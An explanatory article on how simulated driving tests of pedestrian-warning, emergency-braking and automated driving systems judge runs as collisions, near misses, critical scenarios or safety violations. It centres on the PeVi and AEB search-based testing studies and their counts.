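# Critical scenarios and safety violations in simulated driving tests: collisions, near misses and undetected hazards

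## How a simulated driving test is run and judged

A simulated driving test runs driving software in a computer model of traffic. The simulator contains a virtual street with cars and people, and it feeds artificial camera or radar data to the software of one car, called the ego vehicle. Engineers test everything from pedestrian warnings to driverless taxis this way, largely because road testing is slow and dangerous. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles on the road to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated system is 20% safer than an average human driver. In a simulator, a pedestrian can step in front of a car thousands of times without anyone being hurt. Researchers have used different criteria to decide which runs count as failures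 of the software.

### One run from start to verdict

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used a simple set-up to test PeVi, a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians.

A run begins with a scene, a snapshot of the road and everything on it. Here the ego vehicle drives along a straight urban street and one pedestrian crosses from the right. The street stays the same in every run, but five values vary: the car's speed (1 to 25 metres per second), the pedestrian's starting distance ahead of the car (20 to 85 metres) and to the side of it (2 to 15 metres), the pedestrian's walking direction, and the pedestrian's speed (1 to 5 metres per second). Once these values are set, the scene develops over time, and the whole sequence is called a scenario.

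The simulator advances in small time steps and produces two kinds of data at each one, which Zhong and colleagues call the state and the observation. The state holds the true position and speed of every object. The observation holds only what the sensors would deliver, such as the image from a front camera. A system that does its own detection receives the observation and has to infer from it where objects are and how they are moving. Testers keep the state as ground truth, so they can identify a missed detection when the state contains a pedestrian and the detector's output does not. Some studies skip detection and give the driving software the true positions, so missed detections cannot cause the collisions they record.

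In PeVi, a sensor component reports objects in or near a rectangular warning area in front of the car. If an object is close enough to that area and the time to collision is short enough, a vision component checks the camera data at that position to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, the driver sees a warning message. PeVi can miss a pedestrian if the sensor component doesn't pass the object on or if the vision component classifies it as something else.

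The simulation continues after the warning until the car has driven 100 metres, the pedestrian has crossed the road, or the car has passed the pedestrian, with or without a collision. At every time step, the simulator records the distance between the car and the pedestrian, the distance between the warning area and the pedestrian, and the time to collision. The evaluation uses the smallest recorded value of each.

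A rule that software testers call an oracle then determines the verdict. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes an oracle that checks a scenario against each property under test and returns "pass" or "fail" for each one, so a single run can get several verdicts. For example, a car that runs a red light and then stops short of a pedestrian passes on collisions but fails on traffic rules.

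### Warning, braking and driving

How to interpret a collision depends on what the system was supposed to do about it. Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol*, part of the European consumer crash-test programme, distinguishes forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a likely collision by sight and sound, from autonomous emergency braking, which applies the brakes itself. Both are level 0 on the usual six-level scale of driving automation because they intervene only for a moment. A driverless taxi that serves a fixed area is level 4.

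A warning system only warns the driver, so a collision alone does not show that it failed. The car may hit the pedestrian because the driver ignored a timely warning. A warning that comes too late is a failure even if the detector found the pedestrian, which is why Borg and colleagues want to know the time between detection and collision. Braking tests cannot simply be applied to warning systems. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), a standard for car-to-pedestrian braking tests, excludes any system that needs the driver to intervene.

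An emergency braking system has to detect the pedestrian and slow the car, and a failure at either step can cause a collision. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes a braking study that addressed this by including the certainty of the pedestrian detection in its search, on the reasoning that an undetected pedestrian points to a failure of the object-detection component and not of the braking system. A later replication had to drop the measure because the system it tested gave no detailed output on certainty. Without that output, a failure to detect the pedestrian and a failure to brake hard enough can produce similar distance records.

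Software that drives the whole route has more parts that can cause a failure. It must locate itself, perceive other road users, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. It can also fail without a collision, by drifting into the wrong lane or by never arriving because it is deadlocked with another vehicle. But later parts can make up for errors in earlier ones. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) give the example of a camera that misses the vehicle ahead in one frame because of sudden glare. The tracking software will very likely fill in the missing detection and keep the error from affecting the braking. Even an error that does affect the braking causes harm only if the traffic situation is dangerous at that moment.

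### Time to collision

The standard measure of how close a run came to disaster is time to collision, or TTC. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists it as the most used measure of its kind. ICAT's *AIS-185* (2026), an Indian vehicle standard, defines it at any instant as

TTC = longitudinal distance ÷ longitudinal relative speed,

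where "longitudinal" means along the car's direction of travel.

Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, walking straight across the road, and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The pedestrian is not moving along the road, so the relative speed is 15 metres per second and the time to collision (TTC) is 30 ÷ 15 = 2 seconds. If the car does not slow down, after one second the distance is 15 metres and the TTC is 1 second.

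This formula leaves out the pedestrian's sideways movement. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) use a more general version that predicts the motion of both parties and measures the time until they first make contact. If they never do, the TTC is infinite. For a pedestrian who will be in the middle of the car's path in two seconds, both versions give 2 seconds. For one who will be safely across by then, the standard's formula still gives 2 seconds, while the general version gives infinity. Westhofen and colleagues warn that infinite values are common at intersections if the prediction treats each road user as a single point, because two points rarely reach the same spot at the same instant. Giving each road user a size reduces the problem, but they still advise against relying on TTC alone at intersections.

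To judge a run by its time to collision (TTC), someone has to choose the threshold below which it counts as dangerous. TTC is also calculated as if nobody will react, so a low value can come just before a competent stop.

### Searching for dangerous runs

Testers cannot try every combination of inputs, because five inputs with only ten values each already make 100,000. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), which covers tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software, puts a single run at a few seconds. At five seconds per run, all 100,000 would take nearly six days. Borg and colleagues limited each search to 150 minutes.

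Random selection works with any number of simulation runs, but most of the scenarios it picks are harmless. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second takes about 1.2 seconds to cross the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. Unless the car arrives within about that interval, it passes in front of or behind the pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues point out that random samples are independent of each other. This makes it easy to run many at once, but a near miss in one run doesn't improve the choice of the next, and if critical scenarios are rare, the chance of picking one stays low.

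Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. The usual tool is a genetic algorithm, which treats each scenario as a row of numbers and breeds new rows from the most promising old ones. In the PeVi tests it works like this:

1. The program starts with ten scenarios, and the simulator runs them all.
2. A fitness function scores each run, for instance by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian.
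3. The program draws scenarios in pairs and keeps the more dangerous of each pair as a parent.
4. Crossover mixes the numbers of two parents into two new scenarios, and mutation shifts some of those numbers by a random amount, within the permitted ranges.
5. The simulator runs the new scenarios, the best-scoring ones survive, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.

Borg and colleagues used three scores: the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the smallest distance between the warning area and the pedestrian, and the smallest time to collision (TTC). Their algorithm, NSGA-II, compares scenarios on each score separately and ranks one ahead of another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. This method outperformed random search in the earlier PeVi experiments that they replicated.

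Because these searches target dangerous scenarios, their results are not a representative sample of ordinary traffic. If half the runs in a search end in a collision, the collision rate for such encounters on the road may still be different. To estimate that rate, testers need to know how often each combination of speeds and positions occurs on the road. Only nine of the 45 studies in one part of Zhang and colleagues' review used realistic distributions. Comparisons between systems can also mislead because, as Zhong and colleagues caution, a search algorithm may be better at finding one system's weaknesses than another's.

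### The score and the verdict

The fitness function and the verdict rule are easy to confuse because both may use the same distance or the same TTC. The verdict rule needs a threshold, while the fitness function must give a graded score. If the fitness function recorded only "collision" or "no collision", a miss by 20 centimetres and a miss by 20 metres would score the same, and the search would have nothing to guide it.

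*OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, 2023) presents an open-source testing framework that keeps the fitness function and the verdict rule in separate pieces of code. In its example, a pedestrian steps out from a hidden position in front of a car with emergency braking. The search minimises the smallest distance between car and pedestrian and maximises the car's speed at that moment. The verdict rule labels a run critical only if the distance is zero and the speed is above zero, so a run in which the pedestrian walks into a stopped car is not critical. Sorokin and colleagues note that the best solutions "are not necessarily failure-revealing". For example, a run in which the car misses the pedestrian by 20 centimetres at 12 metres per second scores very well in the search but is not critical.

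Even the most dangerous runs count as failures only if they meet a chosen threshold, so changing the threshold can change the number of failures without any new runs. The verdict can also depend on information that the search did not use. In the PeVi tests, none of the three scores measures whether PeVi detected the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues consider detection only afterwards, when they label the runs.

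### What "critical" means

Most studies in this field aim to find "critical" scenarios, but few define the term. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 and found that most gave no explicit definition, so the reviewers had to infer the concept from what each paper measured.

Some studies count collisions. This is the most direct measure, though a crude simulator may fail to reproduce a crash that would happen on a real road. A collision count also doesn't show who was at fault. In one of the reviewed studies, every collision counted as critical, but on inspection some were found to be the pedestrian's fault.

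A larger group relies on surrogate measures of danger: time to collision (TTC), distance, relative speed, or the braking needed to avoid a crash. They usually judge a whole run by its worst moment. Zhang and colleagues caution that the runs a surrogate measure picks out may not fully match those that are really critical. Li and colleagues likewise stress the difference between an observed violation and a risk inferred from such a measure.

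Other studies check the run against a specification, which is a set of written requirements, sometimes expressed in a formal logic that a computer can evaluate. A requirement may apply to the whole car or to only one component. If it applies to one component, a misclassified object can make a scenario critical even if the error has no consequences. A few studies look for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario produces a large change in behaviour.

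Avoidability, meaning whether the system could have done any better, applies to all of these. Most of the reviewed studies in which other road users can change their movements during the run did not consider it. Among the exceptions, one searched for collisions that were almost avoidable, and another constructed scenarios in which a safe response was guaranteed to exist. Li and colleagues call it false rejection when a test fails a car for a situation beyond its normal capabilities. They also describe the opposite mistake, false acceptance. For example, a car that drives through a green light without having to change its speed passes the test, but it might have been driving recklessly.

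These rules can give different verdicts on the same run. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, about 14 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at roughly 8 metres per second even if the detector reports the pedestrian immediately and the car brakes at once. The car fails under a collision rule and under a rule that sets the minimum TTC at one second. It passes a specification that requires only immediate full braking, provided it braked that way, and a study restricted to avoidable collisions excludes the run.

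## Two separate verdicts: the pedestrian-warning study

PeVi only warns the driver, so simulated tests need to check both whether the car and the pedestrian came dangerously close and whether PeVi detected the pedestrian. A 2016 study recorded both for every run. Borg and colleagues later repeated that study in two simulators and defined two verdicts. A run is critical if it ends in a collision or a near miss, and a critical run is also a safety violation if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian.

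### What PeVi has to do

PeVi comes from IEE, a Luxembourg company that supplies sensing systems to car makers. It is mainly meant for poor visibility, when bad weather or darkness may keep the driver from seeing a person or animal ahead.

*Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) describes three kinds of warning area in front of the car. The most urgent is the acute warning area, a rectangle between 60 and 168 metres long, depending on the car's speed. An object there calls for a red alert, while objects in the other areas call for an orange or yellow one.

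The main requirement in the 2016 study is about alerts. PeVi shall generate a red, orange or yellow alert when it detects an object in the matching area, and it shall do so in different weather, on different roads and at different speeds. Taken literally, this wording would let a blind system pass, because a system that never detects anything never has to generate an alert. Borg and colleagues test a version that demands the detection itself. PeVi must detect a pedestrian when three conditions hold:

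- the pedestrian is in the acute warning area or at most 0.2 metres from its boundaries
- there is a risk of collision
- the pedestrian is close to the car.

This requirement came from car makers, who did not define "risk of collision" or "close". The researchers worked with PeVi's engineers to make these terms measurable, and the results became the three scores that guide the search. Two are based on distance and one on time to collision (TTC).

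### How the 2016 study searched for failures

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues listed several things that can affect a camera that looks for pedestrians: the movements of the car and the pedestrian, the light, the weather, the shape of the road, parked cars and trees, and the camera's field of view. Their program could change only the movements automatically in PreScan, the commercial simulator they used, and someone had to set everything else by hand. The search therefore varied only the five values that set the movements.

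Each run had one car and one pedestrian, and both kept a constant speed. An expert at the company suggested this to keep the tests simple. As a result, the car did not brake when PeVi showed a warning, and the pedestrian did not jump back.

After each run, the researchers had the positions of the car and the pedestrian at every time step, a yes-or-no value for collision and, from PeVi, a separate yes-or-no value for detection. The search did not use the detection value, but it was meant to find missed detections indirectly. Ben Abdessalem (2019) explains in *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, that the tests should make a collision likely and a detection unlikely, for example because the pedestrian is very close to the car or something blocks the camera's view.

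The three scores were kept separate because metres and seconds cannot be meaningfully added. The engineers also wanted to examine a range of dangerous situations, such as pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view, and a single combined score would have given them only one "worst" scenario.

Time was the main constraint. One PeVi simulation took two minutes on average, so a 150-minute search had room for about 75, or seven generations of ten scenarios. To get further in the same time, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues trained neural networks, called surrogate models, to predict the three scores without running the simulator. Each prediction came with a margin of error. If a new scenario was unlikely to make the top ten even at the favourable end of that margin, the program skipped its simulation. This cut the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. However, the networks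 first needed 1,000 simulated examples to learn from, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each.

The researchers then ran three methods 40 times each: random search, the genetic algorithm NSGA-II, and NSGA-II with surrogate models. They compared the results mainly by hypervolume, a measure of how far the three scores in a set of scenarios have moved towards their minimum. From 30 minutes onwards, the version with surrogate models did significantly better than random search. After the first 50 minutes, it also did better on average than plain NSGA-II, but that difference was not statistically significant.

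This comparison has two limitations. The statistical test against random search covered the version with surrogate models, while Borg and colleagues used plain NSGA-II in their replication. Hypervolume measures how close the encounters were, so the result shows that the search finds more dangerous crossings than random search does, but not that it finds more pedestrians whom PeVi misses.

The evidence on missed pedestrians comes from chosen examples, so it cannot show how often PeVi fails. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed the company's engineers scenarios with fog, snow and rain, roadside objects that blocked the camera, and curved or sloping roads. In all the examples they published, PeVi either missed a pedestrian in the acute warning area or detected the pedestrian very late, just before the collision. An expert at the company confirmed that manual testing had not produced such scenarios.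 The engineers also learned at which car speeds, pedestrian speeds and walking directions PeVi was more likely to fail, which was useful for repairing the system.

### The two definitions

Borg and colleagues added explicit thresholds, which make it possible to count:

- **Near miss:** the smallest distance between car and pedestrian is 1 metre or less, or the smallest TTC is 0.5 seconds or less.
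- **Critical scenario:** the run ends in a collision or a near miss.
- **Safety violation:** the run is critical and PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian.

A collision also meets the distance threshold, because the distance falls to zero. The term "near miss" therefore adds information only for runs without contact.

Four invented runs show how the definitions work. In each, the pedestrian crosses from the right and the car keeps its speed.

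| Run | Smallest distance | Did PeVi detect the pedestrian? | Critical? | Safety violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeVi warns two seconds ahead, and the car hits the pedestrian | 0 m | Yes | Yes | No |
| PeVi gives no warning, and the car hits the pedestrian | 0 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| PeVi gives no warning, and the pedestrian just gets across | 0.6 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| PeVi gives no warning, and the car passes long before the pedestrian reaches its path | 11 m | No | No | No |

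The collision after a timely warning is critical, but it does not count against PeVi. The simulated car has no driver to act on the warning, so the collision would have happened even with a perfect detector.

The narrow escape does count against PeVi. The pedestrian survived only because of the timing of the two movements. At a slightly different walking speed, there would have been a collision as well as the missed detection.

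In the last run, the pedestrian starts 60 metres ahead and 14 metres to the side, and walks towards the road at 1 metre per second. The car travels at 20 metres per second and draws level after three seconds, when the pedestrian is still 11 metres away. PeVi did not report the pedestrian, so this is a missed detection in the ordinary sense. The run gets neither verdict because the pedestrian was never in danger and PeVi was not required to detect them.

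### What the counts show

Borg and colleagues ran 40 searches in PreScan and 40 in Pro-SiVIC, another commercial simulator. Each search returned its ten best scenarios, giving 400 per simulator.

| | PreScan | Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Critical scenarios | 400 | 400 |
| Safety violations | 229 (57.3%) | 236 (59.0%) |
| Detections | 171 (42.8%) | 164 (41.0%) |
| Collisions | 396 (99.0%) | 345 (86.3%) |

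All 800 scenarios were critical, and PeVi missed the pedestrian in somewhat more than half of them. In every run where PeVi did detect the pedestrian, the car still hit the pedestrian because, as Borg and colleagues point out, PeVi only warns and does not brake.

This last fact shows how collisions and detections overlap. In PreScan, 396 runs ended in a collision, including all 171 runs with a detection, so PeVi missed the pedestrian in 396 − 171 = 225 collisions. There were 229 safety violations, so the other 229 − 225 = 4 were near misses. The same subtraction for Pro-SiVIC gives 345 − 164 = 181 collisions with a missed pedestrian, and 236 − 181 = 55 near misses.

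| | PreScan, collision | PreScan, near miss | Pro-SiVIC, collision | Pro-SiVIC, near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeVi detected the pedestrian | 171 | 0 | 164 | 0 |
| PeVi missed the pedestrian | 225 | 4 | 181 | 55 |

If a tester had ignored the detection value and failed PeVi for every collision, PeVi would have failed 396 PreScan runs instead of 229. It would have failed all 171 runs in which it detected the pedestrian and passed the 4 near misses in which it did not. In Pro-SiVIC, it would have failed 164 runs in which it detected the pedestrian and passed 55 in which it did not. The collision and detection rules would have given different verdicts on 175 of the 400 runs in PreScan (44%) and 219 of the 400 in Pro-SiVIC (55%).

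Under the collision rule, PeVi passes 59 runs across the two simulators, even though it missed the pedestrian in every one. All 335 runs with a detection fail. Some of those detections may have come too late to help a driver, but a collision count cannot identify them because it treats all 335 runs alike.

The separate verdict also helps engineers look for causes. Borg and colleagues used a decision tree, a method that splits the runs by their input values, to find when violations occur. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations happened when the car was going faster than 68 km/h. In both simulators, every run at 72 km/h or more was a safety violation. Collision labels would have been nearly useless for this in PreScan, because only four runs ended without a collision.

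### Where the definitions fit the requirement badly

In these tests, "critical" describes the crossing and gives very little information about PeVi. The vehicle and the pedestrian keep their speed whatever PeVi does, so the five starting values determine how close they come. *Search-based Software Testing for ADAS in ESI Pro-SiVIC* (GitHub user mrksbrg, 2019) provides the code for the replication, including a script that calculates the expected smallest distance under ideal conditions from the inputs.

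The same code shows that the search depends little on the detector. PeVi is proprietary, so the code includes a substitute that reports "detected" or "not detected" at random and always gives a TTC of 4 seconds. A constant TTC cannot guide the search, but the two distance scores can, so the program still finds dangerous crossings without a working detector. If the random answers are evenly split, about half of the critical runs would also count as safety violations.

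A second difficulty is that the warning area appears in the requirement but not in the definition of a safety violation. Suppose a car moves at 5 metres per second and a pedestrian walks into its rear door, 4 metres behind the front bumper. The car covers those 4 metres in 0.8 seconds. If the pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second, they were still 1.2 metres from the side of the car when the bumper passed. With a warning area that extends half a metre beyond the car on each side, the pedestrian was never closer to it than 0.7 metres, so no detection was required. Under the definition, though, this is a safety violation because the car collided with an undetected pedestrian.

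Such cases are probably rare among the 800 scenarios, because the search also minimises the distance to the warning area. The published counts cannot confirm this, because they do not show how many violations met the 0.2-metre condition. A stricter definition would add that condition, and the simulator already records the distance needed to check it.

The 59 near misses may all have gone undetected because PeVi passes an object to the camera only if the TTC is below a threshold. A pedestrian who is about to clear the car by half a metre is not on a collision course, so the TTC may never fall that low. PeVi would then never check whether the object is a person, and the run would end without a detection even though every component worked as designed. These runs break the requirement only if a narrow escape involves a "risk of collision", which the car makers left open. The 225 and 181 undetected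 collisions therefore seem to be the more certain part of the violation count.

The time threshold of 0.5 seconds adds less than it seems to. In these runs the vehicle and the pedestrian keep the same speed and direction, as the TTC calculation assumes, so a TTC of half a second should be followed by an impact half a second later. The run would then count as critical because of the collision, even without the time threshold. Only the distance threshold could identify a near miss, unless the sensor calculates TTC differently from the definition.

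The TTC also comes from PeVi's own sensor component, not from ground truth. It stays at 4 seconds whether the sensor fails to detect the pedestrian or the pedestrian remains far away, so a total sensor failure can look like a harmless run on this measure. The distance between car and pedestrian does not depend on detection, so a run still counts as critical if an undetected pedestrian comes within a metre of the car.

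### Looser uses of the same words

Borg and colleagues define the terms precisely but use them inconsistently. Their introduction describes critical scenarios as those that break or nearly break the safety requirements, "and hence, result in a safety violation". By their later definitions, however, 171 critical scenarios in PreScan and 164 in Pro-SiVIC were not safety violations.

When discussing scenarios re-run in the other simulator, the paper shortens "safety violation" to "unsafe" and calls all other runs "safe". A run is therefore "safe" even when PeVi detects the pedestrian and the car then hits them, which happened in all 335 runs with a detection. The label is defensible as a statement about PeVi's requirement, but a reader who sees only a table of safe and unsafe scenarios would be unlikely to guess that the safe ones include collisions.

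mrksbrg counts any result of optimising the three scores as a critical scenario, without applying a threshold. Even a search that ended with the car and the pedestrian 5 metres apart would produce ten "critical" scenarios. The difference did not affect the published counts, since all 800 scenarios also met the thresholds, but it would matter in a study with a weaker search or a safer set of inputs.

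### Why 57% is not a failure rate

PeVi missed the pedestrian in 57.3% of the PreScan scenarios. This does not show that it would miss more than half of all pedestrians on the road, or even of those in danger.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, separate testing that aims to find faults from testing that aims to estimate how reliable a system is. They define the failure rate as the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it meets in real use. If the scenarios fall into groups, it can be written as

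failure rate = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ,

where θ is the probability of failure within a group and p is the share of that group in real driving.

PeVi's overall miss rate depends heavily on the share of crossings that happen at high speed, as an invented example shows. Suppose PeVi misses every endangered pedestrian when the car is travelling at 72 km/h or more, and 10% of them at lower speeds. If half of the test scenarios are at high speed, PeVi misses 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55% of endangered pedestrians in the tests. If only 2% of dangerous crossings on real urban streets happen at such speeds, the same system misses 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.8% of endangered pedestrians there.

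Even the 11.8% would apply only to dangerous crossings. To get the rate for all crossings, a tester would have to multiply it by the share of crossings that become dangerous, which the PeVi results don't include. All 400 scenarios from each simulator were critical because the search succeeded in finding such scenarios, so this result doesn't show how often crossings become dangerous in real traffic.

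Statisticians can correct for a biased choice of tests by reweighting the results, a method called importance sampling. A type of scenario that appears ten times too often in the tests gets a tenth of the weight. Zhao and colleagues note that this requires knowing, at least approximately, the distribution from which the tests came. For PeVi, a tester would have to work out how likely NSGA-II was to produce each scenario, and would also need data on how people drive and walk on the relevant streets.

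Weighting cannot make up for missing scenarios. None of the 400 PreScan scenarios had the car travelling slower than 36 km/h, although the search could choose speeds as low as 3.6 km/h. The PreScan results therefore do not show how PeVi performs in slow traffic, which is common on urban streets like those simulated.

The scenarios are also less varied than 400 independently drawn crossings would be. Each search generates new scenarios from its own earlier ones, so the ten it delivers may be very similar, and a margin of error that assumes independence would be wrong. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) go further in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, arguing that NSGA-II-type searches are poorly suited to covering the whole range of inputs that cause failures. Such a search is designed to find the best compromises between its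 scores, and failures can also occur far from those.

The bias also matters for repairs. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Removing many such faults may improve safety less than removing a few that cause failures often. The PeVi tests found a clear weakness at 72 km/h and above, but how much a repair would improve safety depends on how often drivers meet pedestrians at those speeds.

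## The view that the vehicle's behaviour decides: collisions as the failure

Under the PeVi definitions, a car can run into a pedestrian without PeVi failing the test. Many other studies assess the whole vehicle and count a collision as the failure. This criterion suits systems that brake or steer, because they can prevent the collision.

### The case for counting collisions

Errors inside driving software injure people only if they affect how the car moves, and many errors don't. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MoDitector* using Pylot, a driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. They took 100 normal simulated runs and disturbed the output of one module at a time. When they randomly shifted or resized the boxes that mark detected objects by up to 10%, an average of 3% of the runs failed. This rose to 6% with changes of up to 20%,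 and to 19% with changes of up to 50%. A test that failed Pylot for every inaccurate box would therefore mostly report harmless errors. However, the experiment did not remove any boxes, which is what happens when the software misses a pedestrian, and an error is less likely to cause a failure in a normal run than in a close encounter.

Contact is also easy to record. The simulator stores the outline of every object, so a program only has to check at each time step whether two outlines touch. Nobody has to decide how close is too close, or how certain a detector must be before its output counts as a detection.

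For some driving software, testers have little to judge besides the vehicle's behaviour. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. If it produces no list of detected objects, a tester cannot look up whether it missed a pedestrian. In a survey of practitioners, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 65% of those who test end-to-end systems used black-box testing, which considers only the system's overall behaviour. Half used grey-box testing, which draws on some internal information. Some end-to-end models do output detections, so this argument does not apply to them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the detections from one such model, DiffusionDrive, to check whether it had detected a road user before hitting it.

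Without such an output, testers can inspect the camera images by hand, as Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) did in *Safe2Drive*. They tested two end-to-end models, LEAD and SimLingo, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD hits the child at 20.7 km/h and SimLingo at 35.9 km/h. The researchers used the images to find out how much time each model had. The child was visible for 1.2 seconds before the impact with LEAD and for 0.65 seconds with SimLingo. The researchers could not tell from these times whether either model recognised a child.

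The collisions need no such interpretation. On ten routes with jaywalking pedestrians, LEAD collided on seven and SimLingo on five. Sahu and colleagues also distinguish between collisions without looking inside the models. Their safety score drops by a fifth for each collision in which the car did not slow down in the preceding 20 frames.

### A braking test in which detection is part of the failure

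In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an automated emergency braking (AEB) system. The same four researchers had written the 2016 PeVi study, also with IEE. Like PeVi, AEB detects pedestrians with a sensor component and a camera component, but it applies the brakes instead of showing a warning.

The researchers took the main failure from AEB's requirements: the system detects a pedestrian with high certainty, but the car still hits the pedestrian at a relatively high speed. They call a run critical if

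F₁ < 50 cm **and** v₂ > 0.5 **and** F₂ > 30 km/h.

F₁ is the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the field of view, a cone-shaped area in front of the car. The camera component supplies v₂, the probability that the detected object is a pedestrian. F₂ is the car's speed at collision, or −1 if there is no collision. All three conditions must hold, and the thresholds come from the AEB specification.

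The failure therefore includes a successful detection. If AEB detects a pedestrian ahead with fairly high confidence and the car still hits them at more than 30 km/h, either the braking was inadequate or the detection came too late.

Four invented runs show how this rule differs from the others. The pedestrian is in the field of view in all four, and a certainty above 0.5 counts as a detection.

| Run | Certainty | Speed at impact | Critical under the braking rule? | Safety violation under the PeVi rule? | Failure if every collision counts? |
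|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB recognises the pedestrian but brakes too weakly | 0.9 | 45 km/h | Yes | No | Yes |
| AEB does not recognise the pedestrian | 0.2 | 45 km/h | No | Yes | Yes |
| AEB recognises the pedestrian and brakes hard, but not in time | 0.9 | 20 km/h | No | No | Yes |
| AEB recognises the pedestrian and stops 3 metres short | 0.9 | No impact | No | No | No |

In the second run, the car hits an undetected pedestrian at 45 km/h. The certainty is only 0.2, so the second condition fails and the run is labelled non-critical, like the run in which the car stops in time. This label makes sense for engineers looking for braking faults, but it would mislead anyone who took "non-critical" to mean "safe". Among collisions at more than 30 km/h in the field of view, the braking rule picks out those with a detection, and the PeVi rule picks out those without one. To find all of them,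 a tester needs both rules, or a plain collision count with a speed threshold.

The same gap may have affected the study's own results. When early results did not show curved roads as dangerous, the researchers investigated and found an error in the time to collision (TTC) that the sensor reported. This error had caused some collisions to be labelled non-critical. TTC is not in the formula, so the error probably acted through detection. If the sensor reports too high a TTC, it never passes the pedestrian to the camera component, and the certainty stays low. In that case, the sensor fault would have both caused collisions and removed them from the list of failures.

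### What the braking tests found

The PeVi search had varied only the movements of the car and the pedestrian. For AEB, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also varied the shape of the road, rain, snow, fog and visibility. These conditions alone give 11,242 combinations. At 1.2 minutes per simulation, running each once would take more than nine days.

The researchers combined the genetic algorithm NSGA-II with decision trees to direct the search. After a few generations, the program labels all runs so far as critical or non-critical and builds a tree from them. It then continues the search only in branches where more than half of the runs are critical, and later builds a new tree from the larger set of runs.

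They ran this version and plain NSGA-II 15 times each, for 24 hours per search. Plain NSGA-II produced 708 distinct scenarios, of which 411 (58%) were critical. The version with decision trees produced 1,045, of which 731 (70%) were critical. That is 78% more critical scenarios, and the larger number of distinct scenarios contributed more to the increase than the higher critical share did.

The trees also show where the failures are concentrated. By the end of the search, the critical regions made up only 3.5% of the input space on average. In two of the regions the researchers showed to three IEE engineers, the car was travelling faster than about 36 km/h on a curve with a radius of 15 to 40 metres. The engineers found this plausible, because on such curves a pedestrian enters the camera's view late and AEB has little time to brake. A wider-angle camera or a second camera might help.

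In this explanation the cause is late detection, but the formula seems designed to find faults that occur after detection. It uses a single certainty value for the whole run and does not record when AEB reached that value, so it cannot distinguish late detection from weak braking. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, starting 13 metres before the pedestrian, is still moving at 30 km/h when it reaches them. If the car is any closer than that when the pedestrian comes into view, the run is critical even when AEB reacts at once. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues accept that physical limits make some of these failures unavoidable, and suggest that the car could warn its driver to slow down in such places.

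### Violation lists for complete driving systems

Studies of software that drives the whole route often use "safety violation" without reference to detection. An early example is *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, the 2021 study of Baidu's Apollo. The study's safety goal is that the car "shall not crash into pedestrians on collision course", and it counts any crash with a pedestrian as a violation.

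Despite the title, these tests could not reveal a missed pedestrian, because the SVL simulator bypassed Apollo's own detector and sent Apollo the true positions of all objects. The search varied the weather, the time of day and the colours of the other road users, but none of these changes could hide a pedestrian from the software. Any fault the collisions exposed must therefore lie in a later step, such as prediction, planning or control.

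The genetic algorithm in that study was limited to 200 runs. It tried to minimise a fitness function that subtracted 1,000 points for every accident. It found twice as many collisions as random testing did in the same number of runs. Many of these collisions did not happen again when the researchers repeated the run with the same inputs, mainly because Apollo does not behave identically each time. A single collision therefore shows that Apollo can hit the pedestrian in that scenario, but not that it usually does.

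Later studies have added other kinds of bad driving. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, count four events as safety violations:

- the ego vehicle collides with another vehicle
- it crosses a solid lane marking
- it drives through a red light
- it stands still for more than 15 seconds although it could continue along its route.

*Drivora* (2026), which presents another testing tool, likewise gives a long standstill as an example of a violation, next to front and side collisions.

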